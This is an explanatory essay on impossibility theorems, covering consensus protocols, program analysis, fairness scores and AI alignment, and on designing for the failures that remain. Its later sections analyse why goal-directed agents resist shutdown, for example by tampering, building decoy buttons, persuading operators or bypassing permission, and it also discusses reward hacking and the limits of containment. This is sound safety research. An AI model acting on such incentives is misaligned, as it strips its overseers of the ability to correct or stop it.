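# Accepting impossibility results about agents and designing for the failures that remain

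## What a no-go theorem is and what it means to accept one

A no-go theorem is a proof that no system can meet a stated set of conditions together. The name comes from theoretical physics, where it refers to a proof that an approach fails even though it seemed as if it should work, according to nLab's *no-go theorem* (an entry in a wiki for mathematics and physics). Logic and economics have famous theorems of this kind. In roughly the past decade, AI safety researchers have added several about artificial agents, which are systems that choose actions to pursue a goal. These theorems concern properties most people would want in an agent: that it lets its operators switch it off, that nobody can game its target, and that it can show its own reasoning to be sound.

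A designer who accepts a no-go theorem treats its conclusion as fixed for design purposes and stops looking for a premise to drop. The designer then aims for a weaker property that some system can actually have, and puts the remaining effort into the failures that this property allows. Some researchers consider this realistic. Others think it gives up too early, because the conclusion is guaranteed only when the premises hold, and designers sometimes find they can drop one.

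### The halting problem

The best-known example in computing is Alan Turing's 1937 proof that no checker can correctly determine, for every program and input, whether the program will eventually stop or run forever. Suppose such a checker existed. Someone could use it to write a new program, Contrary, which takes the text of a program and runs the checker on that program with its own text as the input. If the checker's verdict is "stops", Contrary goes into an endless loop, and if the verdict is "runs forever", Contrary stops. When Contrary runs on its own text, it does the opposite of the checker's verdict about it, so the checker is wrong either way. The argument assumes nothing about how the checker works, so it covers every checker anyone could write.

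Turing ruled out only a single method that works on all programs, always answers whether they will stop, and is never wrong. Programmers still establish every day that particular programs will stop.

### Three limits on agents

Corrigibility is an agent's disposition to let its operators correct it or shut it down, without resisting or inviting either one, or manipulating the operators. Corrigibility is difficult to achieve because most goals go better if the agent is still running. The theorems here rule out an agent that pursues goals competently, has preferences of a certain innocuous-looking kind, and reliably leaves its own shutdown button alone. They build on work that Nate Soares and colleagues published in 2015, and the philosopher Elliott Thornley later made them more general.

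A proxy is a measurable objective that stands in for what people want, as exam marks stand in for learning. A proxy is hackable if some change of behaviour raises its score while lowering the true value. The theorem rules out unhackable proxies except under strong conditions. *AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable nor Sufficient* (Großmann, 2026) credits the formal result to a 2022 paper by Skalse and colleagues.

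Self-trust is an agent's warrant for relying on its own future reasoning, or on a successor that reasons as it does. The logician Martin Löb published the relevant theorem in 1955. Brcic and Yampolskiy (2021) state it informally in *Impossibility Results in AI*, a survey of more than forty such results: a consistent formal system cannot, in general, prove its own soundness.

These limits are not equally firm. Brcic and Yampolskiy's survey lists Löb's theorem as proved, but lists the impossibility of reliably interrupting an agent as unproved, or proved only under limited assumptions. It also lists no proof for Goodhart's law, the informal observation that a measure tends to become unreliable once people optimise for it. Later theorems by Thornley and by Skalse and colleagues gave both subjects a formal basis, but each theorem rests on conditions, and someone with good reason to reject a condition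 can set aside the conclusion.

They also differ in what they limit. The shutdown and proxy theorems limit what engineers can build, because given the premises, no agent or proxy with the desired property exists, while the halting problem and Löb's theorem limit what engineers can check. A formal system can be sound without being able to prove its own soundness, and a program can be certain to halt although no general method will establish it. When the limit is on checking, a designer can often use only systems simple enough to check, or build the property in from the start, though either choice narrows the range of systems available. Neither option works when the limit is on building, so the designer has to give up one of the premises or some of the property.

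### Rejecting a premise, redefining the goal, accepting the limit

*Haag as a How-To Theorem* (Freeborn, Gilton and Mitsch, 2023) describes a case that illustrates the possible responses to a no-go theorem. The economist Kenneth Arrow proved around 1950 that, with three or more options, no rule for combining people's rankings into one collective ranking meets a short list of fairness conditions. These conditions require that the group prefers A to B if everyone in it does, that no single voter dictates the outcome, and that the group's ranking of A against B doesn't depend on where people put C. In the mid-1990s the US Forest Service had to plan land use in part of the Shoshone National Forest around a proposed oil and gas lease, and it had to involve the oil company, local industries and government bodies, which disagreed about the plans. On a straight reading of Arrow's theorem, there was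 no fair way to combine their views. The Forest Service used participatory planning anyway, and Freeborn and colleagues report that the plans became more sustainable.

They compare a theorem's assumptions to the dials of a combination lock. Arrow proved that one combination fails, which leaves others to try. The Shoshone case shows how to reject one of his assumptions, that voters may rank the options in any order. The legally required environmental impact statement put the plans in a natural order. If each voter likes a plan less the further it lies from their favourite in that order, then with an odd number of voters some plan beats every other in a head-to-head vote. The Forest Service could count itself twice to get an odd number.

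The Forest Service could also redefine the goal. It needed a plan that the parties would not challenge, so they had to see the procedure as fair and transparent. The procedure did not have to meet Arrow's technical conditions, or even produce a complete ranking every time.

Or it could have accepted the limit, picked a voting rule, worked out which fairness condition the rule breaks, and prepared for the disputes that would follow. Accepting a limit is easy to confuse with redefining the goal, because both end in a weaker requirement. But a designer who accepts the limit still wants the original property and must deal with its absence, whereas one who redefines the goal has concluded that the property was never needed.

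A single theorem can draw all three responses, as the halting problem does. A programmer can reject the premise about "any program" by considering only machines with a fixed amount of memory. Such a machine has finitely many internal states, so without new input it must eventually halt or return to an earlier state, in which case it will loop forever. In principle one can run it and watch, though a real computer has far too many states for this to be practical. A programmer can instead redefine the goal and settle for a checker that sometimes prints "don't know". Or a programmer can accept that there will be no verdict in advance and attach a timer that kills any program still running after ten minutes, knowing that it will sometimes kill one that was about to finish.

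In the literature that followed Arrow's theorem, Freeborn and colleagues found that pessimism about the original goal was the least popular response. Dardashti (2021), in *No-Go Theorems*, observes that such theorems "have stopped whole research programs". Dardashti's doctoral thesis separates the parts of a theorem that one might give up (the goal, the physical and background assumptions, the framework, and the mathematical structure) and takes supersymmetry as its case study. Theorems of the 1960s appeared to forbid any interesting combination of the symmetries of space and time with the internal symmetries that relate kinds of particle to each other. Supersymmetry got around this limit because physicists allowed a wider mathematical notion of symmetry than the theorems had assumed, and nobody would have looked for a way around the limit if everyone had accepted it.

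That history does not make it a mistake in general to accept a no-go theorem. Freeborn and colleagues grant that Bell's theorem did undercut attempts to explain quantum statistics by hidden local causes, because physicists regard its assumptions as close to untouchable. Whether to accept a theorem therefore depends largely on whether its premises are modelling conveniences or claims nobody would give up. It also depends on what one wants to use the theorem for. *Reconsidering No-Go Theorems from a Practical Perspective* (Cuffaro, 2016) argues that certain quantum no-go theorems, though striking when the question is what the world is fundamentally like, have no force when the question is which physical systems people can build. Similarly, the theorems about agents concern idealised agents, and applying them to a particular machine takes a separate argument.

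### The case for acceptance

Brcic and Yampolskiy make the mildest version of the case. They describe impossibility results as "guidelines, reminders, and warnings" for researchers in AI safety and policy, and they want research to start from the hypothesised limits of AI and work inwards to current technology, instead of reacting to each new system. They conclude that perfect safety cannot be proved, because deductive systems have limits of the kind Turing and Löb found and because AI systems operate in a physical world whose axioms nobody knows. Probabilistic guarantees remain attainable. Accepting this means accepting the fairly general point that we can't be absolutely certain about complicated systems, which is hard to dispute. They also acknowledge that some of the theorems in their collection are too specific, or have hidden assumptions that limit their use. One of them is Yampolskiy's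 proof that perfect explicit control of an AI is impossible, where explicit control means that the system carries out every order literally. According to the survey, that proof applies equally to control over humans, and even to a person's control over themselves. People manage without this kind of control, which suggests that nobody needs it.

In *The Impossibility of AI Containment*, Haider defines complete control as the ability to predict an AI's actions fully and to ensure that it keeps to safety requirements in every possible scenario. Haider argues from five separate constraints that nobody can have this control over a superintelligent system, and concludes that developers should "abandon the pursuit of absolute control" and accept "a small but non-zero error rate". Developers would instead spend their money and computing power on detecting deviations from expected behaviour and limiting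 their effects.

The practical advice is sensible, but some of the argument for it confuses the two kinds of limit. Haider's computational argument comes from Alfonseca and colleagues (2021), who imagine an arbitrarily complex program containing a routine that harms people. Deciding whether the program will ever run that routine, in every state of the world, is as hard as the halting problem, so no general procedure can decide it. This is a limit on checking, and it leaves open whether someone could build a particular system, even a very capable one, that is safe and show that it is. The proof therefore doesn't establish that "containment is impossible".

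Großmann, a researcher at the German Research Center for Artificial Intelligence, argues that alignment (getting AI systems to act in accordance with human intentions or values) is not a problem that someone will solve once, after which development can safely proceed. He says the goal has no stable definition, because values differ between people and change over time, partly under the influence of AI itself. He also thinks that nobody can guarantee that a complex system will meet even a fixed definition in open-ended use, and that individually aligned systems can still do harm together. Waiting for a solution that may never come, he writes, "risks delaying measures that are already needed". These include continuous monitoring of how AI affects society, clear responsibility for whoever deploys an agent, and institutions that can absorb disruption.

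Großmann concedes that developers can achieve narrow, well-specified objectives under restricted conditions, and that worst-case results about verification do not mean every restricted system is hard to verify. He also says that alignment research has value. Much of his practical conclusion would hold even if he were wrong about impossibility, since monitoring and clear responsibility would be just as necessary if a solution were twenty years away. The impossibility claim matters for whether anyone should plan on these protections being temporary.

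Thornley takes the opposite view of such theorems, which he says "can guide our search for solutions" to the shutdown problem. An agent that doesn't interfere with its shutdown button must violate at least one of the theorems' conditions, so he proposes asking of each condition whether developers could train a useful agent to violate it, and whether the violation would help keep the agent under control. On his first pass, he found no condition where both answers were a clear yes. Someone inclined to accept the theorems would take this as evidence that none of the conditions can be dropped, but Thornley took it as a reason to examine them more closely, and he focused on the assumption that an agent can always compare any two prospects.

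People can agree on which attempts to get around a no-go theorem have failed and still disagree about when to stop trying. Mathematics won't settle that question, which depends on how much effort further searching takes and on what happens in the meantime to systems whose safety depends on the search succeeding. A designer who installs protections while others keep searching loses little if the search succeeds. This is some reason to accept a limit when designing a system, even while doubting that the limit is permanent.

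### What acceptance leaves behind

Residual failure is failure that remains possible after every planned protection is in place. Risk managers have long used a similar idea. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology's AI risk management framework defines residual risk as the risk remaining after treatment, and Article 9(5) of the EU's AI Act requires providers of high-risk systems to ensure that the remaining risk is judged acceptable. Neither document specifies what "acceptable" means. In *Acceptable Misalignment*, van Lier, Marinucci and colleagues (2026) try to fill this gap for autonomous robots that keep learning after they leave the factory.

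Van Lier and colleagues also begin from impossibility, but they derive it from philosophical difficulties (who gets to choose the values, which ones, what happens when they change, how to encode them) and not from a theorem. They compare the problem to designing a playground, where children will fall whatever the designer does, so the designer keeps the heights low and the ground soft. But they insist that misalignment does not become acceptable just because it is inevitable. They require that the remaining risk have credible limits, that someone can publicly justify it, with attention to who bears it and who had the power to accept it, and that the judgement stay open to revision. They hold that a low probability does not excuse a catastrophic or irreversible harm, while a fairly frequent failure may be tolerable if people can easily contain and repair it.

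Protections can themselves add to the failures that remain. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026), a paper on safety cases (structured arguments, with evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use), contains an example. A developer trains a language model on human feedback to make it refuse dangerous requests, finds that some harmful answers still get through, and adds another kind of training to reduce them. Training on human feedback can also make a model more sycophantic. A named person, the "risk owner", may then decide to accept the extra sycophancy or to spend more on reducing it. A risk owner who accepts it is accepting a specific failure with a known cause, which is much more definite than accepting that AI is risky.

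The usual way to define a residual failure precisely is to give a bounded guarantee, meaning one with a stated limit such as a probability of failure, a time horizon, a set of inputs or an assumption. A guarantee for the ten-minute timer could include all four by stating that, over the next year, fewer than one in a thousand programs on this machine will still be running after ten minutes, provided that the files are below a certain size and the clock works. Each limit leaves room for failure, but the designer has planned for failures within the stated probability. If the clock breaks, the guarantee no longer applies, and the one-in-a-thousand figure doesn't measure how likely the clock is to break.

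Brcic and Yampolskiy argue that probabilistic guarantees are attainable, then ask how much is enough. They leave the question unanswered, comparing it to Pascal's wager. The comparison fits a system whose worst failure nobody could undo, because even a tiny probability is multiplied by an enormous loss. For most systems the question is easier to answer, and the answer depends on how often people use the system, how bad one failure is, and whether anyone notices in time.

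## How an absolute requirement is weakened to one that can be met

A designer who wants a bounded guarantee usually starts from an absolute requirement, writes out everything it demands, and loosens one of the demands. Take a smoke alarm. The absolute requirement would be that for every fire in the building, at every moment, the alarm sounds at once and with certainty, and that it never sounds without a fire. Nobody can build that alarm. Words such as "every", which logicians call quantifiers, are the natural place to start loosening, because a single bad case refutes a claim about every case. The designer can:

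- allow a small probability of failure, so that the alarm sounds for 999 fires in 1,000
- limit the domain or the time horizon, so that the alarm covers only smoky fires, in rooms with a detector, for ten years
- tolerate false alarms, so that burnt toast also sets it off
- add an assumption about the environment, such as that someone changes the battery every year
- accept lower performance, so that the alarm may take a minute to sound

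Each option leaves a different failure to plan for, and the options can interfere with each other. For example, when people tire of false alarms and take the battery out, the assumption about the battery becomes false.

The wording of a probabilistic requirement also matters. An alarm with a 99.9% chance of sounding for each fire, whatever its kind, is much better than one that sounds for 99.9% of the fires that happen to occur. The second alarm may miss every fire of some rare kind, and an arsonist can set fires of that kind.

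### Computers that have to agree

Distributed computing, the study of computers that cooperate by exchanging messages, has an unusually complete record of a field weakening a requirement after a proof that it could not be met. In 1985, Fischer, Lynch and Paterson's *Impossibility of Distributed Consensus with One Faulty Process* proved that no deterministic protocol can guarantee agreement on even a single yes or no if messages may take arbitrarily long and one computer may crash. A protocol is deterministic if a computer in a given state always reacts to a given message in the same way.

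The problem comes from databases. If a bank transfer involves several computers, they must either all record it or all discard it. Fischer and colleagues required only that no two computers reach different decisions, that both decisions be possible (which excludes a protocol that always answers "no"), and that some computer eventually decide in every run with at most one crash. They also assumed that the network delivers every message exactly once and that computers never send false messages. But there is no limit on how long a message takes and there are no synchronised clocks, so the computers cannot tell a crashed computer from a slow one.

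A situation is undecided if both answers are still possible, depending on the order in which messages arrive. The proof begins by showing that some starting situation is undecided. If none were, the computers' initial votes would always settle the answer. Some set of votes would lead to "yes" and another to "no", and changing one computer's vote at a time would turn the first set into the second, so at some step a single changed vote would flip the answer. If that computer crashes before it sends anything, the others must still decide, because the protocol tolerates one crash. They are in the same position whichever way it would have voted, so they reach the same answer in both cases, which contradicts the assumption that the initial votes always settle the answer.

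Next, Fischer and colleagues show that an unlucky order of events can keep the situation undecided. They claim that the network can deliver any message waiting to reach a computer, P, perhaps after a delay, and still leave both answers open. If it couldn't, the delivery would always settle the answer. There would then be some other single step where delivering P's message just before the step settles the answer as "yes", and delivering it just after settles the answer as "no". If that step happens at a different computer, the two steps lead to the same situation in either order, so their order can't change the answer. If it also happens at P, suppose P falls silent before taking either step. The others must eventually decide without P, since it may have crashed. But P may only be slow, and when it resumes it can still commit the group to either "yes" or "no". One of these contradicts what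 the others have already decided.

The network can postpone a decision this way forever, even while serving each computer in turn and delivering its oldest message. Every message arrives and every computer keeps running, but none ever decides. The protocol fails because it must be able to continue without any one computer, even though that computer may still be running.

Fischer and colleagues wrote that their impossibility results for agreement "do not show that such problems cannot be 'solved' in practice". They called for more realistic assumptions about timing and for less strict requirements, such as requiring a decision only with probability 1. Their paper also contains a weaker result, that there is a deterministic protocol that always reaches agreement if a majority of the computers are running at the start and none crashes after that.

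### The weaker targets

Other researchers took up both suggestions. Dolev, Dwork and Stockmeyer, in *On the Minimal Synchronism Needed for Distributed Consensus*, varied the assumptions about timing to see how each affects the number of crashes a system can tolerate. The survey *Randomized Protocols for Asynchronous Consensus* lists four ways researchers have got around the theorem: randomness, assumptions about timing, failure detectors, and stronger synchronisation between computers than the original model allows.

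The first weakening used randomness. Fischer and colleagues announced their theorem in March 1983, and later that year Ben-Or's *Another Advantage of Free Choice* presented a protocol in which the computers toss coins. Decentralized Thoughts' *Asynchronous Agreement Part Two* (2022) describes the steps for a group in which fewer than half of the computers may crash. Each computer begins a round with a value, 0 or 1, sends it to everyone, and waits until it has values from a majority. If these are all the same, it proposes that value to everyone; otherwise it sends a blank. It then waits for second messages from a majority. If they all propose the same value, it decides on that value. If only some of them propose a value, it adopts that value for the next round. If all of them are blank, it tosses a coin.

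The coins can't cause disagreement. Two computers never propose different values in the same round, because any two majorities have a member in common and that member sent only one value. If one computer decides, it has seen a majority of the computers propose its value, so every other computer that completes the round sees at least one of those proposals and adopts the same value. In the next round they all decide on it. The coins matter only while the group is split, and with probability one they eventually all fall the same way, though the endless run is still possible in principle.

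Ben-Or claimed that this guarantee holds even against a scheduler that has full information about the system and times the messages to keep the group split. The probability is therefore the same for every schedule. The protocol is simple and had long appeared in textbooks, but a proof came almost thirty years later, in Aguilera and Toueg's *The correctness proof of Ben-Or's randomized consensus algorithm* (2012).

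Ben-Or gave up speed as well as absolute certainty. A hostile scheduler can spoil a round if even one computer's coin differs from the rest. Three coins all match one time in four, but twenty-one match about one time in a million, so the expected running time can grow exponentially with the number of computers. It stays constant if the protocol has to tolerate only about √n crashes among n computers, according to a reader's notes on *Another advantage of free choice (Extended Abstract)*.

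*Consensus in the Presence of Partial Synchrony* (Dwork, Lynch and Stockmeyer, 1988) kept the protocol deterministic and added an assumption about the network. In one version of partial synchrony, message delays have a fixed upper limit that nobody knows in advance. A computer can then wait, give up, and try again with a longer wait, until its waiting time exceeds the limit. DISC (2007), a conference on distributed computing, announced a prize for the paper and credited it with helping people understand that a system can stay safe at all times and make progress when the network is stable. If the network never becomes stable, the computers may never decide. Nobody can prove from the protocol that it will, because that depends on cables and traffic.

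In 1996 Tushar Chandra and Sam Toueg moved the assumption into a separate component, the failure detector, which gives each computer a list of the others that it suspects have crashed. The list can be wrong and can change. They showed that the working computers can agree if they are a majority, every crashed computer eventually stays on the lists for good, and some working computer eventually stays off all of them. Nobody can build such a detector in the setting of the original theorem, because it would allow the agreement that the theorem rules out. In practice engineers build detectors from time-outs, so the detectors still depend on the network, but engineers now know exactly how good the time-outs have to be.

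These protocols all guarantee unconditionally that no two computers decide differently, but whether they reach a decision depends on chance or on the network. That suits a bank, which can usually wait for a stalled transfer more easily than it can fix contradictory records. Other randomised protocols instead stop after a fixed number R of rounds, with a probability of 2^−R that the result is wrong (about one in a thousand for ten rounds). This may be better for a control system that must act by a deadline.

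### Program analysers that raise false alarms

In 1953 Henry Gordon Rice extended Turing's result on the halting problem to every behavioural property that some programs have and others lack. By Rice's theorem, no checker can correctly determine for every program whether it has such a property. Suppose a checker could always determine whether a program ever prints "hello". To find out whether a program P halts, one could write a new program that runs P with its output hidden and then prints "hello". The new program prints "hello" exactly when P halts, so the checker would solve the halting problem, which Turing had proved impossible.

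People who write program analysers have long accepted this theorem, and many respond by tolerating false alarms. Suppose a program takes a number x between −5 and 5, computes x·x + 1, and divides by the result. The division is safe, because the result is at least 1. A simple analyser tracks only the range each value lies in and treats the two factors of x·x as unrelated numbers. It calculates that x·x lies between −25 and 25, so x·x + 1 lies between −24 and 26. That range includes zero, so the analyser warns of a possible division by zero.

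The analyser is sound, meaning that it never passes a program that has the error, but it is incomplete because it also rejects some error-free programs. The programmer can rewrite the line or use an analyser that reasons more precisely about squares, though by Rice's theorem no refinement will remove every false alarm for every program. The approach can still work very well in a limited domain. In 2003 Astrée, an analyser by Patrick Cousot and colleagues, proved that the primary flight control software of the Airbus A340, a program of more than 100,000 lines, had no run-time errors. Developers of AI systems face a comparable choice because of a trilemma about certifying those systems.

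Soundness alone is too easy to achieve. An analyser that rejects every program is sound, and computers that never reach a decision never disagree. A weakened requirement therefore also needs a minimum level of usefulness, which is why Fischer and colleagues required that both answers be possible. Rice's theorem doesn't determine how many false alarms are acceptable, since that depends on what programmers will tolerate.

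### Theorems that also rule out near misses

Fischer and colleagues' theorem rules out guaranteed agreement, but Ben-Or's protocol reaches agreement with probability 1. Some impossibility theorems leave less room. Accepting one helps a designer only if it still allows systems that almost meet the requirement.

In 2016, Jon Kleinberg, Sendhil Mullainathan and Manish Raghavan studied risk scores for two groups of people, such as a court's estimates of how likely defendants are to reoffend. The scores should be calibrated, so that in each group 30% of the people with a score of 30% reoffend. The people who reoffend should have the same average score in both groups, and so should the people who don't. They proved that scores can't meet all three conditions, even approximately, unless the two groups reoffend at nearly the same rate or the predictions are nearly perfect.

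Algebra shows the conflict. Let p be the proportion of a group that reoffends, y the average score of those who do, and x the average score of those who don't. Calibration makes the group's average score equal to p, so p·y + (1 − p)·x = p, which gives x = (1 − y)·p/(1 − p). If half of one group reoffends, x = 1 − y for that group. If a fifth of the other group reoffends, x = (1 − y)/4. The same x and y can satisfy both equations only if y is 1 and x is 0, which means the scores predict perfectly.

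Allowing a small difference between the groups hardly helps. If reoffenders have the same average score in both groups, and the designer lets the averages for the others differ by one percentage point, the reoffenders' average must still be at least about 98.7%, which is nearly perfect prediction. Kleinberg and colleagues proved in general that scores can come close to meeting all the conditions only if they come close to perfect prediction or the two groups reoffend at nearly the same rate. If reoffenders average a more realistic 60% in both groups, the others average 40% in one group and 10% in the other. A designer who accepts this theorem has to drop one of the conditions or defend a gap of that size to the people it affects.

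In *The Alignment Trap*, Yao (2025) claims that, under conditions described as general, any result that rules out perfect AI safety also rules out safety with a small error. Those conditions would have to exclude cases like agreement among computers, where guaranteeing a decision is impossible but reaching one with probability 1 is possible. Yao also takes safety to mean a proof covering every possible input, which is the requirement a designer would normally relax. The paper is a single-author preprint whose main theorems were still being formally checked when it appeared, and it is a weak basis for giving up on safety with a small error.

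### The cost of agreeing on many objectives

Nayebi (2026), in *Intrinsic Barriers and Practical Pathways for Human-AI Alignment*, proves lower bounds that hold even when agents need only agree approximately and may sometimes fail. In Nayebi's model, N agents, some of them human, try to agree on M objectives, such as helpfulness or honesty. Each objective assigns a score between 0 and 1 to each of D possible states of the world. The agents start with different information and different beliefs about which state is likely, and they exchange messages. They succeed if, for every objective, any two agents' expected scores differ by at most ε with probability greater than 1 − δ.

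The bounds depend on how the agents communicate. In the table, ν measures how far apart the agents' beliefs are at the start, and every bound omits a constant factor.

| Who is communicating | Least cost in the worst case |
|---|---|
| Agents using any protocol at all | M·N²·log(1/ε) bits |
| Agents whose beliefs don't move further apart than they began | M·N²·(ν + log(1/ε)) bits |
| Agents who change their beliefs gradually and build a shared starting belief before anything else | M·N²·(D·ν + log(1/ε)) bits |
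| Agents with limited computing power who learn each other's beliefs by sampling | 1/ν samples, which can be exponential in D |

Nayebi chose generous assumptions for all but the last row. The agents are perfectly rational and have unlimited computing power, their messages arrive without noise, none of them tries to mislead the others, and everyone knows how the others' information is structured. If even these agents need a lot of communication to agree, Nayebi argues, real ones will need at least as much. The agents don't start from a shared set of beliefs, though, and that matters a great deal. *Barriers and Pathways to Human-AI Alignment* (Nayebi, 2025), an earlier version of the paper, describes a result by the computer scientist Scott Aaronson that agents who do share their starting beliefs can agree with an amount of communication that doesn't depend on the number of states.

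These results set a minimum on how much the agents must communicate, but agreement remains possible. Nayebi also gives a protocol with which the idealised agents always reach agreement, using on the order of M·N²·D + M³·N⁷/(ε²δ²) messages. The minimum for every protocol is very low for small problems. With ten objectives, five agents and a tolerance of 0.01, it is about 1,700 bits before the constant factor, roughly as much as 200 characters of plain text. It becomes prohibitive only when the number of objectives is enormous. Thirty yes-or-no facts about the world already give about a billion states, so a separate objective for each state would mean a billion objectives.

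Loosening the tolerance from 0.01 to 0.1 only halves the floor, however many objectives there are, and allowing more frequent failures doesn't lower it, because δ doesn't appear in the formula. Cutting a million objectives to ten makes the floor 100,000 times lower. So a designer who accepts this result should narrow what the agents have to agree on, and will gain little from tolerating looser agreement about everything. Nayebi recommends the same in a post about the work, *From Barriers to Alignment to the First Formal Corrigibility Guarantees*. In Nayebi's example, a coding agent has to write complete, working code and has no need to "solve morality". Separate theorems by Nayebi treat corrigibility as another short list of objectives. Nayebi also plays down the N² term in the post, because people mostly need AI systems to agree with them and care less whether the systems agree with each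 other.

Nayebi draws a bolder conclusion from the bound on sampling, that reward hacking (the gaming of a proxy) is "globally inevitable" in large state spaces. The reasoning is that an agent that learns by sampling will probably miss a state with a probability of one in a million unless it takes about a million samples. To make the number of samples grow exponentially with D, Nayebi assumes that the crucial state has a probability of about e^−D. For a hundred states, that is less than one in 10^43. A state this rare matters only if the harm in it is extraordinary or if somebody steers towards it. Nayebi's practical advice, to concentrate testing on the states where failure would be dangerous, seems right even if "inevitable" is too strong.

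### Worst cases and typical cases

Under Nayebi's lower bounds, agreement requires this many bits for some objectives and some starting beliefs. The bounds don't establish how often real people and real systems are in that position. In the comments on *From Barriers to Alignment*, a defender of the bound argued that pretraining, the stage in which a language model learns from a huge body of text, doesn't avoid it, since the bits have to come from somewhere. A critic agreed, but answered that 30 trillion tokens of text contain about 10^15 bits, more than the network can store, and that some bits are much easier to obtain than others. This is a strong reply to the bound as a forecast of the effort required, because people have already written most of that text, while their time to answer new questions is scarce. The reply is weaker where people disagree or have never written down what they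 want.

Fischer and colleagues' theorem has the same limitation. Their endless run requires the network to delay every message by exactly the wrong amount forever. If small random disturbances upset the timing, a deterministic protocol for computers that share memory reaches agreement in time that grows at most logarithmically with the number of active computers. This randomness comes from the environment instead of the computers' own coin flips, so the guarantee holds only while the environment stays random. An attacker who controls the timing precisely enough can bring the endless run back, so a designer who expects one needs Ben-Or's coin flips. An AI system that searches hard for high scores can pose a similar problem, because it may find rare bad states that random testing would almost never reach.

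## Shutdown and correction with a bounded chance of failure

People who run an AI agent would like its shutdown button to work every time. In 2015 Soares and colleagues broke that wish down into five conditions, which Nayebi (2025), in *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents*, restates roughly as follows:

- The agent shuts down when someone presses the button.
- It has no incentive to stop people pressing the button.
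- It has no incentive to press the button itself or to get someone else to press it.
- Any agents that it creates also obey shutdown commands.
- Until someone presses the button, it pursues its normal goal as well as it can.

A program with no goals can easily meet the first four, but an agent with a goal usually has a reason to stop people from pressing the shutdown button. A designer could reward the agent for being shut down, but the agent will still resist if the reward is too small, and may frighten people into pressing the button if it is too large. Stuart Armstrong proposed a method called utility indifference, which adjusts the reward so that the agent expects the same score whether or not it is shut down. Carey and Everitt (2023), in *Human Control*, report that this removes the incentive to influence the shutdown instruction, but gives the agent no reason to maintain equipment needed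 only for shutdown or to avoid creating other agents that ignore the button.

### The off-switch game

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues (2017) studied when a robot would let a person decide whether it acts. In their off-switch game, the robot tries to do what the person wants but is unsure what that is. It can act at once and bypass the switch, switch itself off, or propose the action and wait for the person to either let it proceed or switch it off.

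Suppose the robot thinks its plan has a 90% chance of being worth 1 to the person and a 10% chance of being worth −2, while being off is worth 0. Acting at once is worth 0.7 on average. If the person always judges the plan correctly, waiting for their decision is worth 0.9, so the robot waits. But if the person gives the wrong answer one time in five, waiting is worth only 0.68, and the robot does better by acting without permission. If the robot is mistakenly certain that its plan is good, it has no reason to wait even for a perfect judge.

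Carey and Everitt list both failures, an unreliable human and a robot with mistaken beliefs. Mistaken beliefs are the more serious problem, because they are a large part of why people want an off switch. Nayebi describes a further complication, found by Garber and colleagues (2025). When the robot and the person each see only part of the situation, giving the person more information can make the robot less willing to wait, because a decision to wait also conveys information.

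### Why a useful agent cares about its button

Robots in the off-switch game maximise an expected score. *The shutdown problem* (Thornley, 2024) proves three theorems about a wider class of agents, assuming only that an agent acts as if it had beliefs and preferences between prospects, which are possible futures with probabilities attached.

His First Theorem covers a situation where the agent can leave the button alone, try to prevent a press, or try to cause one, and where its choice affects only the chance of a press. An agent that prefers the button unpressed will reliably try to prevent a press, and one that prefers it pressed will reliably try to cause one, if the agent meets six conditions:

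- Its preference between two prospects doesn't depend on what else is on offer.
- Its preferences are transitive, so if it prefers A to B and B to C, it prefers A to C.
- If it prefers A to B, it prefers a higher chance of getting A instead of B.
- It predicts what it would do at the next step and takes that into account now.
- It doesn't mind, for its own sake, whether it has tampered with the button.
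- It doesn't mind if probability moves between outcomes that it finds equally good.

The idea behind the proof is that the agent tampers because tampering carries no penalty in this setting and makes the future it prefers more likely.

This theorem doesn't apply to an agent with no preference about the button. The Second Theorem shows that such neutrality is rare in an agent whose preferences are transitive, complete, and independent of the other options. Preferences are complete if, for any two prospects, the agent either prefers one or considers them exactly equal. Thornley's example is an agent that looks for facts. It may be shut down early or run for longer, and in either case it finds between zero and five facts and prefers more. If it considers a short run with three facts exactly as good as a long run with two, it must prefer a long run with three facts to that short run. Each short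 run can therefore tie with at most one long run. At most six of the 36 pairs of a short and a long run are ties, and in the other 30 or more the agent cares whether it is shut down.

Tampering usually takes time and computing power, which might be enough to deter an agent. The Third Theorem, which addresses this possibility, keeps the conditions of the Second and adds that the agent cares only about how well it does at each step and when shutdown comes. Any such agent that is at all patient, meaning willing to give up something now for more later, will sometimes sacrifice something to influence the button, and a more patient agent will sacrifice more. For example, an agent that would rather find 101 facts in the next step than 50 now will give up 50 facts now to avoid a shutdown and find 101 in the next step. Thornley thinks an agent needs about this much patience to meet even a low standard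 of usefulness.

Thornley considered dropping each condition. An agent that doesn't think one step ahead would be useless, and one that doesn't prefer better chances probably would be too. Developers could train an agent to dislike tampering, but they couldn't tell whether it had learned to dislike tampering in general or only the methods they had punished. It might still build a decoy button, talk people out of pressing the real one, or get another agent to block it. The dislike might also be too weak to outweigh an unusually good opportunity. Thornley was more hopeful about agents with incomplete preferences. He also discussed impatient agents, which will give up only a limited amount to tamper, so the question is whether people can make tampering require a larger sacrifice than that.

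### Two reasonable conditions that conflict

Audere's post *An Impossibility Proof Relevant to the Shutdown Problem and Corrigibility* uses only two conditions besides the absence of circular preferences. Under "sane pure bets", when two actions lead to the same chance of shutdown, the agent prefers the one with the higher expected value, which is part of pursuing its goal well. Under "weak indifference", the agent prefers any action that would turn out better both if it is shut down and if it isn't. An agent that violates weak indifference accepts a worse outcome in both cases to change its chance of shutdown.

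Audere's example involves two countries at war and a courier who carries bets, and a commenter suggested reading it as a story about shutdown. In that reading, the agent has a 10% chance of being left running if it behaves alarmingly and a 90% chance if it behaves reassuringly. It also bets on whether it will be left running or shut down. A winning bet pays 1, but betting on the outcome that its behaviour makes likely costs 0.1.

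| Behaviour and bet | Value if left running | Value if shut down | Chance of being left running | Expected value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alarming, bets on running | 1.0 | 0.0 | 10% | 0.1 |
| Alarming, bets on shutdown | −0.1 | 0.9 | 10% | 0.8 |
| Reassuring, bets on shutdown | 0.0 | 1.0 | 90% | 0.1 |
| Reassuring, bets on running | 0.9 | −0.1 | 90% | 0.8 |

If the agent behaves alarmingly, the sane pure bets condition requires it to bet on shutdown. Given that bet, behaving reassuringly is better whatever happens (0.0 instead of −0.1, and 1.0 instead of 0.9), so weak indifference requires the agent to switch behaviour. Once it behaves reassuringly, sane pure bets requires it to bet on running. Given that bet, behaving alarmingly is better whatever happens, so the agent must switch back. These preferences are circular, so no agent with coherent preferences can meet both conditions in every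 situation.

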